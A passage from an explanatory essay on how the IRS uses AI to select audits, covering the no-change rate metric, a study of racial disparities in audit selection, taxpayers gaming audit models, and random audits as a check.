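GAO found these gaps because it could look at the internal list and interview officials. Members of the public who read only the published list would not have known what was missing. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

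### Overseers have metrics too

An audit office, like a benefits agency, judges itself by numbers that only partly reflect its purpose. One of the IRS's key metrics is the no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct. A low rate is good for honest taxpayers, who would rather not be audited, but keeping it low can conflict with recovering as much unpaid tax as possible. TIGTA reports that when the IRS tested a model for choosing which individual returns to audit, the model raised both the tax assessed per hour of work and the no-change rate. Managers had not decided whether to use it.

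Suppose a tax office can audit either ten waiters, each of whom has certainly underpaid by $500, or ten complex partnerships, one of which has underpaid by $1 million. Auditing the waiters would bring in $5,000 with a no-change rate (the share of audits that find nothing to correct) of 0%, while auditing the partnerships would bring in $1 million with a rate of 90%. An office that uses AI to minimise its no-change rate will audit the waiters.

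*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't record taxpayers' race. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit in this group. Choosing returns to minimise the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed tended to increase the audit rate for Black taxpayers, while choosing the returns with the most underreported tax did not.

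The people under scrutiny can also learn how an overseer chooses its targets. A partnership that knows when the IRS runs its model can file afterwards, and one that can guess what the model flags as risky can restructure its transactions. AI makes such guesses easier to test, just as it helps legislators check a draft law for loopholes and helps promoters look for loopholes in the final law.

Random audits are the best defence against both problems. The IRS already audits a representative sample of taxpayers to estimate how many comply. Taxpayers can't avoid being sampled by studying the model, and the results show what the model misses. They also give the agency a baseline for testing whether its AI selects taxpayers better than chance. But most people audited at random have done little wrong, so an agency under pressure to lower its no-change rate (the share of audits that leave the tax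 owed unchanged) has a reason to cut random audits first.
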